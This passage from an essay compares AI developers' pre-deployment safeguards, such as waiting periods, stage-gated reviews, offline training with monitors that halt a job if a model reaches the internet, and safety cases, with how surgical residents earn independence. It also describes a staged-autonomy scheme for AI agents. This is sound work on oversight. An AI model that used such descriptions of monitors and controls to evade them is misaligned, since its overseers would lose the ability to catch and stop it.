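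A waiting period does not guarantee that anyone finds a problem. Fourteen days of thorough testing could be more useful than 90 days in which a model sits idle. An advantage of Anthropic's rule is that it keeps a new model out of research on improving AI capabilities but allows other work, including safety research.

OpenAI ties its checks to the stage a model has reached instead of a number of days. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets different safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, and the company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. For the research stage, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training takes place without an internet connection, that the system automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

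Two months earlier, OpenAI had gone further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It concedes that rigorous safety cases are harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. A review can therefore become a formality if nobody knows what evidence would justify stopping the run.

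In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will affect society gradually, even if its capabilities improve quickly, because people and organisations take time to adopt new technology and adapt to it. They recommend policies that make society more resilient. If they are right, reviewing a new model for a month delays AI's benefits by less than a month, because hospitals and companies would not have used the model straight away.

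### Independence one task at a time

Entrustment ratings let attendings trust a resident with a hernia repair but not yet with a thyroid removal. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents, which would earn independence separately for each skill.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watch people work, producing nothing | Guides the agent |
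| Sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Prepare work for use | Approves it before it has any outside effect |
| Autonomous | Do the task alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

An agent enters the sandbox once a person authorises it after a period of observation. To move up from the sandbox or the draft stage, it needs a new authorisation, and the share of its work that people correct must have fallen and be below a set limit. If an automatic quality score is available, enough of its work must pass that too. If quality falls, the system moves the agent down without waiting for a person. It makes sense for moving down to be easier than moving up, because restricting a good agent for a day usually does less harm than trusting a bad one.

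Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention, and they recommend occasionally planting errors to check. Another flaw in their rule is that an agent that had never needed a correction could not advance, because the rule requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three batches earlier.

Their small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each comparison, tested ways of improving an agent's professional advice, not these promotion rules. Another AI model scored the advice. The average quality score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the agent received material based on an expert's methods, fell to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics, and returned to 0.957 after the system changed its approach. Both researchers work for a company developing such a system. The staged design is sensible, but nobody has shown that it prevents serious errors.

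In surgery, the attending can provide some of both benefits more simply by staying in the room and keeping quiet. Suppose this halves the extra risk in the earlier example, from 1 percentage point to 0.5, because she steps in before a mistake becomes serious. The break-even benefit also halves, to about 0.04 points. Silent supervision is then worth the risk whenever working alone would be, provided the resident learns at least half as much from it.

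Surgical robots could help attendings keep quiet during an operation by giving them a record to review later. Bobel and Cleary describe an app that records which parts of an operation each person did, and with which instruments and movements. They want the law to protect these records as it protects surgeons' internal reviews of complications. Without that protection, a patient's lawyer could use the same records that help residents learn, and attendings might let residents do less of the operation.

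An AI researcher can have much more freedom at little risk if it works in an isolated environment and a person reviews its results before anyone relies on them. The closest equivalent for a resident is a simulator, but according to Bobel and Cleary, robotic simulator training had not been shown as of 2023 to improve residents' skill in real operations.
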